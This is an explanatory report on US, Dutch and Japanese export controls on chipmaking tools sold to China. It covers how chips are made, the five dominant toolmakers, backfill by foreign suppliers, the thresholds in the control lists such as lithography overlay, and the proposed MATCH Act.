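# Dual-Use Chipmaking Tools and the Foreign Suppliers Still Selling to China under US Export Controls

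## How chips are made and who makes the machines

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is a Chinese company that makes flash memory, the kind of chip that stores photographs on a phone. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department added YMTC and 35 other Chinese firms to its Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence. The department alleged that the firms had acquired American goods, or tried to, in support of China's military modernisation, according to TechNode's *US adds 36 Chinese firms to trade blacklist including YMTC* (2022). Lam Research, a California company that makes machines for etching silicon wafers, therefore needs a licence to sell one to YMTC. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, also makes etching machines but in most cases needs no US licence to sell them to YMTC.

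Official texts call these chipmaking tools "semiconductor manufacturing equipment". They are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same machine can help make a chip for a car or for a missile. Japan and the Netherlands, home to two of the five largest toolmakers, also restrict sales to China, but their rules cover less than the American ones. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would make allied suppliers follow the US rules. It was still a proposal in early December 2026, when the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

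People who want to close the gap argue that it eliminates American jobs, because foreign companies take the orders that American companies must refuse. They also argue that it erodes the US lead in the computing power that artificial intelligence needs. Both claims depend on facts about the industry, such as which machine does what and whether an American company makes a similar one.

### What happens to a wafer

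A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that are usually 300 mm across in modern plants. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip. The fab builds the chips in layers by repeating a small set of core processes, which can add up to hundreds of steps, according to Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to US regulators.

A typical cycle starts with deposition, in which a tool coats the wafer with a very thin layer of insulator or metal. The method depends on the material. Electrochemical deposition plates the wafer with the copper wiring that connects parts of the chip. Chemical vapour deposition uses gases that react and leave a solid film. Atomic layer deposition adds only a few layers of atoms at a time, and fabs rely on it for the most advanced chips, where a slightly uneven film can make the whole device fail.

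Lithography then sets the pattern. A machine called a coater/developer spreads a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, over the wafer. The lithography tool projects a pattern of light onto it, and the coater/developer washes away part of the photoresist, leaving the rest as a stencil. The light largely determines how fine the pattern can be. The most capable lithography tools that China can buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light shone through a layer of water, a technique called immersion DUV lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer patterns, but ASML, the Dutch company that makes the EUV machines, has never shipped one to China.

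An etching tool then cuts the stencilled pattern into the material underneath. Wet etching uses liquid chemicals, while dry etching uses gases, usually as a plasma. Advanced chips depend more on dry etching, according to an analysis of the tool market by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

At some stages the fab also changes the silicon itself. An ion implanter fires charged atoms of elements such as boron or phosphorus into chosen areas of the wafer. A small dose changes how those areas conduct electricity, which allows a transistor to switch on and off. The bombardment damages the silicon crystal, so the fab then repairs it by heating the wafer, a step called annealing.

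Between these steps, cleaning tools strip off leftover photoresist and stray particles, since one speck of dust in the copper wiring can slow a chip down or ruin it. Polishing tools flatten the wafer dozens of times in all, so that each new layer has a level surface.

Inspection tools look for defects, and metrology tools measure whether each feature has the right size and position. Neither alters the wafer, but both help raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. An engineer who finds a fault at the fortieth step can correct it before the fab puts a wafer full of defective chips through hundreds more steps.

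Then the cycle begins again for the next layer. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which collected data from the five largest toolmakers. A fab that lacks the machine for a step can't skip the step, but it can sometimes find another way to do it. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, for example, but they can still print fine patterns by making several passes with an immersion DUV machine. Each extra pass requires more deposition and etching, so withholding one machine can raise a fab's demand for several others. The method is slow and lowers yields, but China's largest chipmaker was using it to produce 7 nm chips by 2023.

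This is one reason US controls reach well beyond lithography. The restrictions the Commerce Department added in December 2024 covered tools for nearly every step in the sequence above: etching, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, metrology, inspection and cleaning (TechNode, *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List*, 2024).

### Nodes and types of chip

The "7 nm" in the last example is a node, the industry's label for a generation of chip technology. A smaller number means denser chips, but the label is only a rough guide to a chip's sophistication, not a measurement of a part's width. Denser chips do the same computing with less power and in less space, which is useful in phones, data centres and weapons. Chips made at older nodes, 28 nm or above, can be cheaper and more durable, and they still run most cars, factory equipment and consumer devices, along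 with many weapon systems.

Nodes apply most naturally to logic chips, which perform calculations. These chips include the central processor in a laptop and the graphics processors that train and run AI models.

Memory chips hold data. One type, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. Another, NAND flash memory, keeps its contents without power, so it is used for storage. NAND makers increase capacity mainly by stacking memory cells in more layers, so the industry ranks NAND by layer count, with 128 layers a common dividing line. Making such a stack relies mostly on deposition tools, which add the layers, and etching tools, which cut through them. NAND makers such as YMTC therefore depend heavily on these two kinds of machine, both of which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell.

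High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several DRAM chips connected by vertical copper wires that run through holes etched in the silicon. These connections let data move very quickly between the memory and the processor beside it. AI chips need a lot of HBM. According to some of the assessments that the House Select Committee on the CCP cites, the supply of HBM is a main limit on how many advanced AI chips China can make, which gives a DRAM fab some importance in AI even though it makes no processors.

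### The five toolmakers

Five companies dominate the market for these machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates their share at 80–85%, based on a comparison of their combined 2024 revenue, $97.5 billion, with an industry association's figure of $117.1 billion for worldwide equipment sales. The comparison is rough because the companies' financial years differ and their revenue includes servicing, but nobody seriously doubts that the market is concentrated.

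| Toolmaker | Headquarters | Main products | Main competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds of tool, except lithography and coater/developers | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron in some lines |
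| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coater/developers, etching, deposition, cleaning | Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA in some lines |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | Canon and Nikon, both Japanese |

The last column matters most for the argument about jobs. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. In dry etching, American companies held 59% of the world market in 2024 and Japanese companies held 29%, according to CSET. In deposition, the figures were 61% and 15%. If a US rule stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine, the customer can ask Tokyo Electron for a similar one, and may already own several of Tokyo Electron's machines.

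The House committee describes ASML, by contrast, as effectively unchallenged by American toolmakers in lithography, its main product line, although they do compete with it in some smaller ones. Dutch companies held 79% of the lithography market in 2024 and Japanese companies 17%, leaving about 4% for everyone else. No American company makes a comparable lithography machine, so none loses an order when ASML sells one to a Chinese fab. The complaint about unfair competition therefore mostly doesn't apply to these sales, though one can still object to them on security grounds.

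Even Tokyo Electron does not compete with American firms in every product. The company held 91% of the world market for coater/developers in 2025 and 23% of the market for dry etching tools, according to Envalith, an investment research firm. Applied Materials, despite its broad product range, makes no coater/developers. Tokyo Electron's total sales in China therefore include orders that an American rival almost certainly could not have won, as well as some that it might have.

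CSET calculated the market shares from worldwide revenue, and its data do not include each machine's destination. The shares therefore show which companies can compete with each other, but not which ones won the business in China.

Chinese toolmakers, led by NAURA, AMEC and Piotech, are growing as well. Between 2019 and 2024, their share of the dry etching market rose from 2% to 11%, and their share of the deposition market rose from 2% to 7%. They have made almost no progress in lithography, where the main Chinese supplier, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had 4% of the market for one older type of machine.

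### The Chinese buyers

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) and its most advanced producer of logic chips. It has been on the Entity List since December 2020. YMTC is the country's largest maker of NAND.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with roughly 70% at the South Korean company SK hynix, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026).

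The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as updated in June 2026, included SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). CXMT is suing to be removed and says it makes chips for civilian and commercial use, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). But CXMT was not on the Commerce Department's separate Entity List in June 2026 because the department had put off adding it, according to Miller's *Analysis of the US Delay on Blacklisting Chinese Tech Firms* (2026). "Restricted" can therefore mean several things, and you cannot tell whether an American company may sell to a firm just from its presence on a US list.

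The last group is fabs linked to Huawei, the telecommunications company that is also China's largest chip designer. The House Select Committee on the CCP names SwaySure, Pengxinxu, Pengxinwei and SiEn, and alleges that Huawei directs these nominally independent fabs. An investment arm of the Shenzhen city government owns the first three, as well as SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that hopes to replace foreign ones.

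The foreign toolmakers mostly share these customers. SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, and CXMT bought from four of the five.

### Parts, service and backfill

A toolmaker's relationship with a fab continues after the sale. Chipmaking tools run around the clock under harsh conditions. Plasma wears away the inside of an etching chamber, pumps and seals fail, and optics drift out of alignment. For as long as a tool runs, the fab needs spare parts, software and engineers who know the machine. It may also buy upgrades that let an older tool do some of what a newer one does.

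Parts and service are a large business for toolmakers. Lam Research (2026) reported $2.47 billion of customer-support revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2026, out of $6.72 billion in total, though that category includes some new equipment of older types as well as service, spares and upgrades. Tokyo Electron's parts and service business brought in about a quarter of its annual revenue. Applied Materials stations trained engineers near its customers' plants, and its services division accounted for 48% of its order backlog in October 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025).

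A fab that loses a supplier loses support for the machines it already has, as well as access to new ones. New US rules for fabs making advanced NAND took effect in October 2022, two months before YMTC was added to the Entity List. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research then stopped supplying YMTC's advanced production lines and supporting the tools already installed there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. Lithography creates the same dependence on a larger scale. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous specialist @lithos_graphein, puts the number of advanced lithography tools running in China at about 350, all of them reliant on ASML for parts and service.

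A customer in YMTC's position will look for another supplier. If a foreign supplier makes a sale that export controls stopped an American supplier from making, the industry calls it backfill. Applied Materials has raised this possibility, telling investors that US controls on sales to China "may also provide an advantage to our international competitors".

In 2019 a Tokyo Electron executive told a reporter that the company would not do business with Chinese clients that Applied Materials and Lam Research were barred from serving, because it wanted the US government and industry to regard it as fair (*Top Japanese chip firms honour US blacklist of Chinese companies*, Oman Observer). The House committee's data show that by 2024 Tokyo Electron was selling to companies on US restricted lists.

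Probably only some of those sales are backfill. For a sale to count, an American company must have had a comparable machine to offer and must have lost the order because of the export rules. An etching machine from Tokyo Electron could meet both conditions. A coater/developer would usually not meet the first, and neither would nearly any lithography machine that ASML sells. An order that Tokyo Electron would have won anyway, on price or because the fab already used its machines, does not meet the second. American companies also lose orders to NAURA and AMEC, but "backfill" generally refers to sales by suppliers in allied countries, and stricter rules for Tokyo Electron would not bring those orders back.

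## Which chipmaking tools count as dual-use

The chipmaking tools that the US government sorts into classes are all dual-use in the legal sense, because the chips they make have both civilian and military buyers. A tool's class determines whether an American supplier needs a licence to sell it to every fab in China or only to certain ones.

The House Select Committee on the CCP calls a machine node-agnostic if it works in both older and advanced chip production. A tool can be dual-use without being node-agnostic. Fabs buy EUV machines, for example, to make advanced chips, and hardly anyone would pay for one to make 28 nm chips. A government can therefore withhold EUV machines from all of China with little effect on the supply of car chips. Withholding ion implanters would affect that supply much more, because fabs need them for nearly every kind of chip.

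### The evidence of military use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the Commerce Department to control items that could serve military programmes threatening the United States or its allies, without requiring it to trace a machine to a weapon. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasoning in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Advanced chips run AI systems and supercomputers, which can improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear ones, and support mass surveillance. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, so the bureau expects civilian progress in chips to reach the armed forces.

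The House committee cites more specific evidence, a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese military published close to 3,000 AI-related contract award notices in 2023 and 2024, and that organisations outside the traditional defence industry won most of the contracts. This is good evidence that the military buys AI from civilian suppliers. But an AI contract may be for software, and that software may run on chips made by a Taiwanese fab. The committee's statement that the military will turn to companies like SMIC for its chips is a prediction.

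The committee also describes SMIC and YMTC as tied to the Chinese military, citing the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A company can be listed for a connection to the military or for contributing to military-civil fusion, which could describe a large part of Chinese industry. The committee is also concerned that YMTC might divert American technology to Hikvision, which makes surveillance equipment that the Chinese state has used against Uyghurs. That concern is more about repression than weapons, and it involves a risk rather than a known transfer.

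None of this evidence connects a particular machine to a particular weapon. Such a link would be hard to establish because each chip passes through so many machines, and the same machines can process civilian and military orders. The evidence is therefore more useful for deciding which buyers to restrict than which machines to restrict. Governments choose between machines mostly by looking at what kind of chip each one can make.

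### How a tool gets onto a control list

The US rules are mainly concerned with what they call "advanced-node" chips. For logic, that means 16/14 nm and below. For NAND, it means 128 layers or more. A DRAM chip counts if it meets any one of three tests:

- Each memory cell covers less than 0.0026 square micrometres.
- The chip stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.
- The chip has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that HBM uses.

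The House committee gives three reasons for drawing the line at 16/14 nm. The industry began using transistors that stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat at that node. China still has little capacity at that node. It is also the level of technology that matters for AI processors.

Since 1996, governments deciding which machines to control have usually started from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty governments agree on a common list of dual-use goods and write it into their own laws. New controls require consensus, and Russia is a member, so it can block one even if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all want it.

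The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls and those of several other international agreements. The 2025 edition also covers technologies that EU member states endorsed even though the parties to those agreements could not reach consensus on them, according to the University of Liège (2025). These additions have their own "500 series" of codes, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains, and include some lithography, etching and deposition tools.

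The United States has its own classification numbers. In 3B001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. In October 2022 the Commerce Department created 3B090 for tools essential to advanced chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more tools and moved the whole group into two existing numbers, 3B001 and 3B002, which cover the tools that need a licence for every buyer in China. The December 2024 rule revised those two numbers and created 3B993 and 3B994 for tools that fabs use more widely. The controls on these more widely used tools apply only to particular fabs and companies.

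The Netherlands and Japan also have national lists. The Dutch list began with the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), a government order that required licences for advanced tools missing from the EU list. Japan introduced its own controls the same year. The House committee considers the Dutch and Japanese country-wide controls similar to the American ones, but not their controls on particular buyers.

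An entry on any of these lists reads like an engineering specification. One entry under 3B001 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes a dry etching machine that cuts straight down into the wafer. The machine falls under the entry if it has all of the following:

- a power source with pulsed radio-frequency output
- gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds
- a chuck (the plate that holds the wafer) with at least 20 separately controllable temperature elements

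If the chuck has 10 to 19 elements, the machine falls under 3B993 instead, which also covers machines with slower valves. A machine with nine elements would fit neither description, although another entry might still cover it. The House committee worries that toolmakers can design products to stay just outside the limits.

The table simplifies the US classes. The last column means only that an ordinary Chinese buyer faces no licence requirement. American companies still need a licence to supply firms on the Entity List.

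| Tool type | Country-wide control (3B001, 3B002) | End-user control (3B993, 3B994) | No control for ordinary buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV; immersion DUV with overlay of 1.50 nm or better | Immersion DUV with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | Dry DUV and older types |
| Etching | Dry etchers with the three features above; some etchers for through-silicon vias | Dry etchers with 10 or more temperature elements; etchers for very deep, narrow holes | Most other etchers |
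| Deposition | Certain cobalt, ruthenium, molybdenum and tungsten processes; some atomic layer deposition | Certain silicon-carbon films in narrow gaps; dense carbon layers | Most general-purpose deposition |
| Ion implantation | A few specialised machines, such as high-current hydrogen implanters | Many standard machines for 300 mm wafers | Machines outside the listed ranges |
| Annealing | None | Heating above 1,000 °C for under 2 milliseconds; some vacuum annealing | Most other furnaces |
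| Cleaning | Single-wafer cleaners with certain special drying methods | Dry removal of surface oxide; some vacuum cleaning | Most other cleaners |
| Coater/developers | Those for EUV photoresist | None | Those for DUV photoresist |
| Inspection and metrology | Inspection of EUV masks | Detection of defects of 21 nm or less; very precise overlay measurement | Less precise tools |

Most entries in the country-wide column cover EUV or materials and structures found mainly in advanced chips. The end-user column contains the node-agnostic tools. Neither column includes coater/developers for DUV, Tokyo Electron's strongest product. Even if an American company made a competing machine, these rules would let both firms sell to most Chinese fabs.

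Other governments classify these tools differently. The current Dutch national list, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), covers several tools from the end-user column, including the immersion scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm and the tools that detect 21 nm defects. A Dutch exporter needs a licence to send these to any buyer outside the EU. The government can grant that licence, so the requirement alone does not show how many machines reach China.

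### One machine on each side of the line

The lithography row contains the most disputed number in the table. US rules put ASML's NXT:2000i under country-wide control and its NXT:1980i under end-user control. Both are immersion DUV machines that can print equally fine lines in a single exposure.

The limit comes from a standard formula:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is 193 nm for both machines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. In air it can't exceed 1, but the layer of water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35, which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* describes as the highest in the industry. The last term, k1, depends on how well the fab controls the rest of the process, and for a single exposure it can't go below 0.25. The best possible result is therefore:

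0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm

Real machines come close to this. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives a resolution of 38 nm for a recent version of the NXT:1980i. Resolution here means half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, so the centres of lines printed in a single exposure are at least 76 nm apart.

The US and Dutch rules use the same formula, with k1 fixed at 0.25, and cover machines that reach 45 nm or less. With 193 nm light, that takes a numerical aperture of at least 1.07, which no dry machine can reach, so the 45 nm limit separates immersion machines from dry ones. It doesn't distinguish the NXT:1980i from the NXT:2000i, because the formula gives 35.7 nm for both.

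### Multiple patterning and overlay

The tightest wiring in a 7 nm chip has lines roughly 40 nm apart, about half the spacing that one exposure can print. A fab without EUV can get there by splitting the pattern in two:

1. It prints lines 76 nm apart and etches them into a temporary layer, called a hard mask.
2. It coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints a second set of lines, shifted by 38 nm so that each one lands midway between two existing lines.
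3. It etches the second set into the same mask, which now has lines 38 nm apart.
4. It etches the combined pattern into the material underneath.

Another method relies less on the scanner. The fab prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for every line. Repeating the process gives four per line. The film's thickness sets the spacing, so the walls line up by themselves, but the fab still needs more exposures to cut them to the right lengths.

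Both methods depend on overlay, which is how accurately a new pattern lands on an existing one. Suppose the lines repeat every 38 nm, with each line and gap 19 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm off, the gaps on either side of a line become 17.5 nm and 20.5 nm. If it lands 2.4 nm off, they become 16.6 nm and 21.4 nm. Uneven gaps change how the wires behave electrically, and a large enough error makes two wires touch.

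Errors also build up when the fab aligns both exposures to an earlier layer. If the two errors are independent, the error between the exposures is about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as large as the error of each one. An overlay of 1.5 nm then gives about 2.1 nm, and 2.4 nm gives about 3.4 nm.

Because the lenses are equally good, regulators used overlay to distinguish the machine that is better at multiple patterning. The legal threshold is based on "dedicated chuck overlay", which compares two patterns printed by the same machine. An immersion scanner falls under US country-wide control if its maximum value is 1.50 nm or less, and under end-user control if that value is above 1.50 nm and no more than 2.40 nm.

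The line is less clear in practice, because a machine in the looser class can sometimes perform like one in the stricter class. When ASML (2015) shipped the first NXT:1980Di, a version of the NXT:1980i, it reported an overlay of 1.2 nm, which seems low enough for the stricter class. But the rule refers to the machine's maximum overlay, and a demonstration may show the machine at its best. The House committee places the NXT:1980i under 3B993, so US officials evidently treat its maximum as above 1.50 nm.

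ASML markets the NXT:1980i for both advanced and mature nodes. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* advertises that model for multiple patterning at advanced nodes, and the company recommends the newer NXT:1980Fi for both advanced and mature ones. The House committee says that fabs such as SMIC can use the NXT:1980i to make large volumes of 7 nm chips, despite the lower yields.

Multiple patterning is slow partly because each exposure takes up machine time. The NXT:1980Di can process 275 wafers an hour, so it can finish a layer that needs two exposures on about 137 wafers an hour, and a layer that needs four on about 69. The NXT:2000i also needs the extra exposures, and its better overlay mainly reduces the number of faulty chips. According to the committee, the NXT:2000i and its successors can work at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, but ASML told the committee that the yield would probably make this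 uneconomic.

Chinese buyers responded quickly to the distinction. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted the NXT:2000i and two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. According to the House committee, Chinese orders for the two newer models fell to zero between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Officially, the buyers said the machines were for older chips.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. The order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), justified this on the grounds that these machines could also help make chips crucial to some advanced military applications. It predicted nine licence applications initially, then five a year. The House committee still describes the NXT:1980i as available to most of China,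 so the Dutch government has presumably been granting licences for many of these sales.

Since November 2025, the two machines have been on different lists in Europe as well. Scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less moved to the EU list, which binds all member states, while those with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed on the Dutch list.

An even older model shows how arbitrary the outer limit can be. ASML lists the *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* with the same numerical aperture, 1.35, and an overlay of 2.5 nm or less. If its maximum overlay is 2.5 nm, the machine exceeds the 2.40 nm limit by 0.1 nm, less than the width of a silicon atom.

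### Parts and upgrades

3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994 cover "specially designed" components and accessories as well as complete machines, because buyers could otherwise import the parts and assemble the machines themselves. "Specially designed" roughly means that a part's design is specific to a listed machine, so a standard pump that fits many kinds of equipment would usually not count.

The lists also cover some upgrades. Under 3B993, a supplier may need a licence for anything that raises the hourly output of a listed immersion scanner by more than 1%, such as three extra wafers an hour on a machine that processes 275. Other entries cover equipment that improves both the resolution and the overlay of an immersion scanner, since a fab could otherwise buy a permitted machine and upgrade it into a restricted one.

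Parts also matter because Chinese toolmakers need them to build competing machines. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House committee. ASML gets critical optical parts only from Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost that supply for long. Chinese companies have no supplier of comparable optics. The committee would therefore restrict important components even when the finished Chinese machine would not meet the technical limits for advanced chips.

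### The chokepoint test

Some American lawmakers would rather judge a machine by whether China could replace it than by technical criteria such as overlay limits and temperature elements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text of the MATCH Act, uses the term "key chokepoint" equipment. A tool or component qualifies if it is subject to US export rules and officials find that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

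The reasoning is sensible. If a Chinese fab can buy an equally good machine from a Chinese company, a ban takes an order away from the foreign supplier but has little effect on the fab. If no Chinese company makes one, the fab has to do without or accept something worse.

Immersion lithography easily passes this test for now. The House committee says China has not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine, though it cites a report that SMIC is testing a prototype from a company linked to the toolmaker SiCarrier. Etching is harder to judge because Chinese companies have been gaining market share. Some of their etchers may be good enough to disqualify the foreign equivalents, while others are probably well behind. Officials would need to know a lot about Chinese factories to decide, and the bill leaves them to work out how to measure "high volume" and "comparable".

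The test also does not measure military value. A tool could be impossible to replace and still matter only for cheap consumer chips. The list would shrink as Chinese toolmakers improved, so a machine could come off it just when China became able to supply its most advanced fabs itself.

In addition to the test, the bill has a list that would automatically include everything in 3B001 and 3B002, as well as the immersion scanners in 3B993 without the overlay limit. This would put the NXT:2000i, the NXT:1980i and the NXT:1965Ci in the same class. Officials would have to apply the test to the other tools in 3B993 and 3B994. They would also have to consider specific components, such as electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers and certain radio-frequency power generators.

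### The effect on ordinary chips

The main objection to country-wide controls on node-agnostic tools is that they would restrict far more than advanced chips. A Chinese fab that makes controllers for washing machines also needs to implant, anneal, clean and inspect its wafers. If it can't get the tools, its customers, including foreign carmakers and electronics firms, may run short of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it designed its controls to limit advanced production without significantly affecting global commercial supply chains, which is why the US government controls these tools by end user.

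The House committee wants country-wide controls on everything in 3B993 and 3B994, and potentially on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, which fabs use widely for chips at around 90 nm and below. It admits that this would affect a significant amount of older production in China, and suggests that suppliers could be allowed to continue servicing existing fabs that pose no major security risk. The MATCH Act would exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate from its country-wide controls.

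The committee replies in part that end-user controls are too easy to evade. A fab can say it is buying an NXT:1980i for 28 nm chips and then use it for 7 nm chips, or another company can buy the machine and pass it on. A country-wide control removes the need to check who uses each machine and for what. The committee says that companies "could be diverting" these scanners but doesn't document a case.

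Another part of the reply is that ordinary chips also have military uses. The committee says military systems rely critically on chips at 45 nm and below, a range that includes many nodes that are far from advanced. This is probably true, but it changes the aim of the policy. A government that agrees would be restricting older chips on purpose and accepting the effect on washing machines.

The committee also argues that other countries would make up the lost production. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said in 2022 that if China were excluded from growth, the fabs "would be built somewhere else" after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". Wennink was explaining why ASML's 2030 sales targets would hold. His argument is less reassuring for a carmaker that needs chips next year, because a new fab takes years to build.

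The strength of the committee's case depends on the machine. It is fairly strong for the NXT:1980i, because Chinese fabs can use that scanner to make 7 nm chips and have no domestic substitute. It is much weaker for a basic 300 mm cleaning tool that a Chinese company may already make. The committee itself would allow licences where a Chinese supplier produces a comparable tool in substantial quantity.

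## Why the same sale can be barred to an American firm and open to a foreign one

An American toolmaker needs a licence to ship an etching machine to YMTC because the machine comes from the United States. In principle, US law can also apply to a Japanese etching machine, since it almost certainly contains chips made with American equipment. But when the Commerce Department extended its rules to more foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted most exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron and ASML therefore mainly follow their own governments' export rules, which place fewer restrictions on particular buyers.

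### How the controls developed

For decades the United States let China buy older chipmaking tools and tried to keep the advanced ones for its allies, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In July 2019 US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for EUV equipment bound for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

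When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, the strict part of the listing covered "items uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", meaning 10 nm and below. Few machines other than EUV scanners are unique to those nodes. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls the licensing policy permissive and says the department later licensed sales of chipmaking tools to SMIC.

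The US rules of October 2022 were much broader. They required a licence to send certain advanced tools to any buyer in China, or to send any goods under US jurisdiction to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. From 12 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required Americans to have a licence to support the development or production of such chips in China. Until then, toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan, install and troubleshoot advanced production lines. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers also did contract research on advanced chip processes for Chinese clients.

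These rules did little to stop Tokyo Electron or ASML from selling what American companies no longer could. US officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to add their own controls, and both did in 2023. Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered immersion lithography and other advanced tools. The Dutch government extended its controls in September 2024 to machines such as the NXT:1980i. In October 2023, the United States expanded its own country-wide list and also applied it to Macau and every other country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

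By late 2024 the Commerce Department had concluded that this was not enough. Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The department responded with two rules on 2 December 2024. One added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also marked 16 entries, nine new and seven existing, with "Footnote 5", which restricts sales of foreign-made goods to those organisations, as Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) explains. The other rule set out which foreign-made tools the restriction covers and which countries are exempt.

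Changes since then have been smaller, at least for chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the December package in January 2025. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The bureau suspended that rule two months later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

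The newest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with Chinese companies that use AI chips remotely through data centres in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern AI chips, the data centres that use them and the checks chip manufacturers must make on their customers. None of them alters the treatment of Dutch or Japanese toolmakers.

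### What brings a machine under US law

A machine can be "subject to" the US export regulations without the seller needing a licence for a particular sale. The exemption for allied countries depends on this distinction.

The simplest basis for jurisdiction is American origin. A machine that Lam Research builds in the United States is subject to the regulations and remains so after it leaves the country. If a Chinese fab later passes the machine to another fab in China, that is an "in-country transfer" under the regulations and may need its own licence. Moving it from a warehouse to the fab that ordered it doesn't count, because the user and the use stay the same.

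US law also applies to American persons. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary that an American company incorporates in Malaysia is generally not an American person, although its parent is. Even when a machine is outside US jurisdiction, an American company can't arrange for a foreign factory to supply it to an advanced Chinese fab, or send engineers to service it there. Some individuals employed by companies based in allied countries are exempt, so an American engineer at ASML is not automatically barred from working on a Chinese order.

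A foreign machine can also come under US law because of the American parts inside it. Under the de minimis rule, a machine going to China is usually subject to the US regulations if more than 25% of its value is "controlled" content, meaning American parts that would themselves need a licence to go there. For example, $800,000 of controlled parts in a $4 million Japanese machine is 20% of its value, which isn't enough to bring it under the regulations, but $1.2 million is 30%, which makes the whole machine subject to them.

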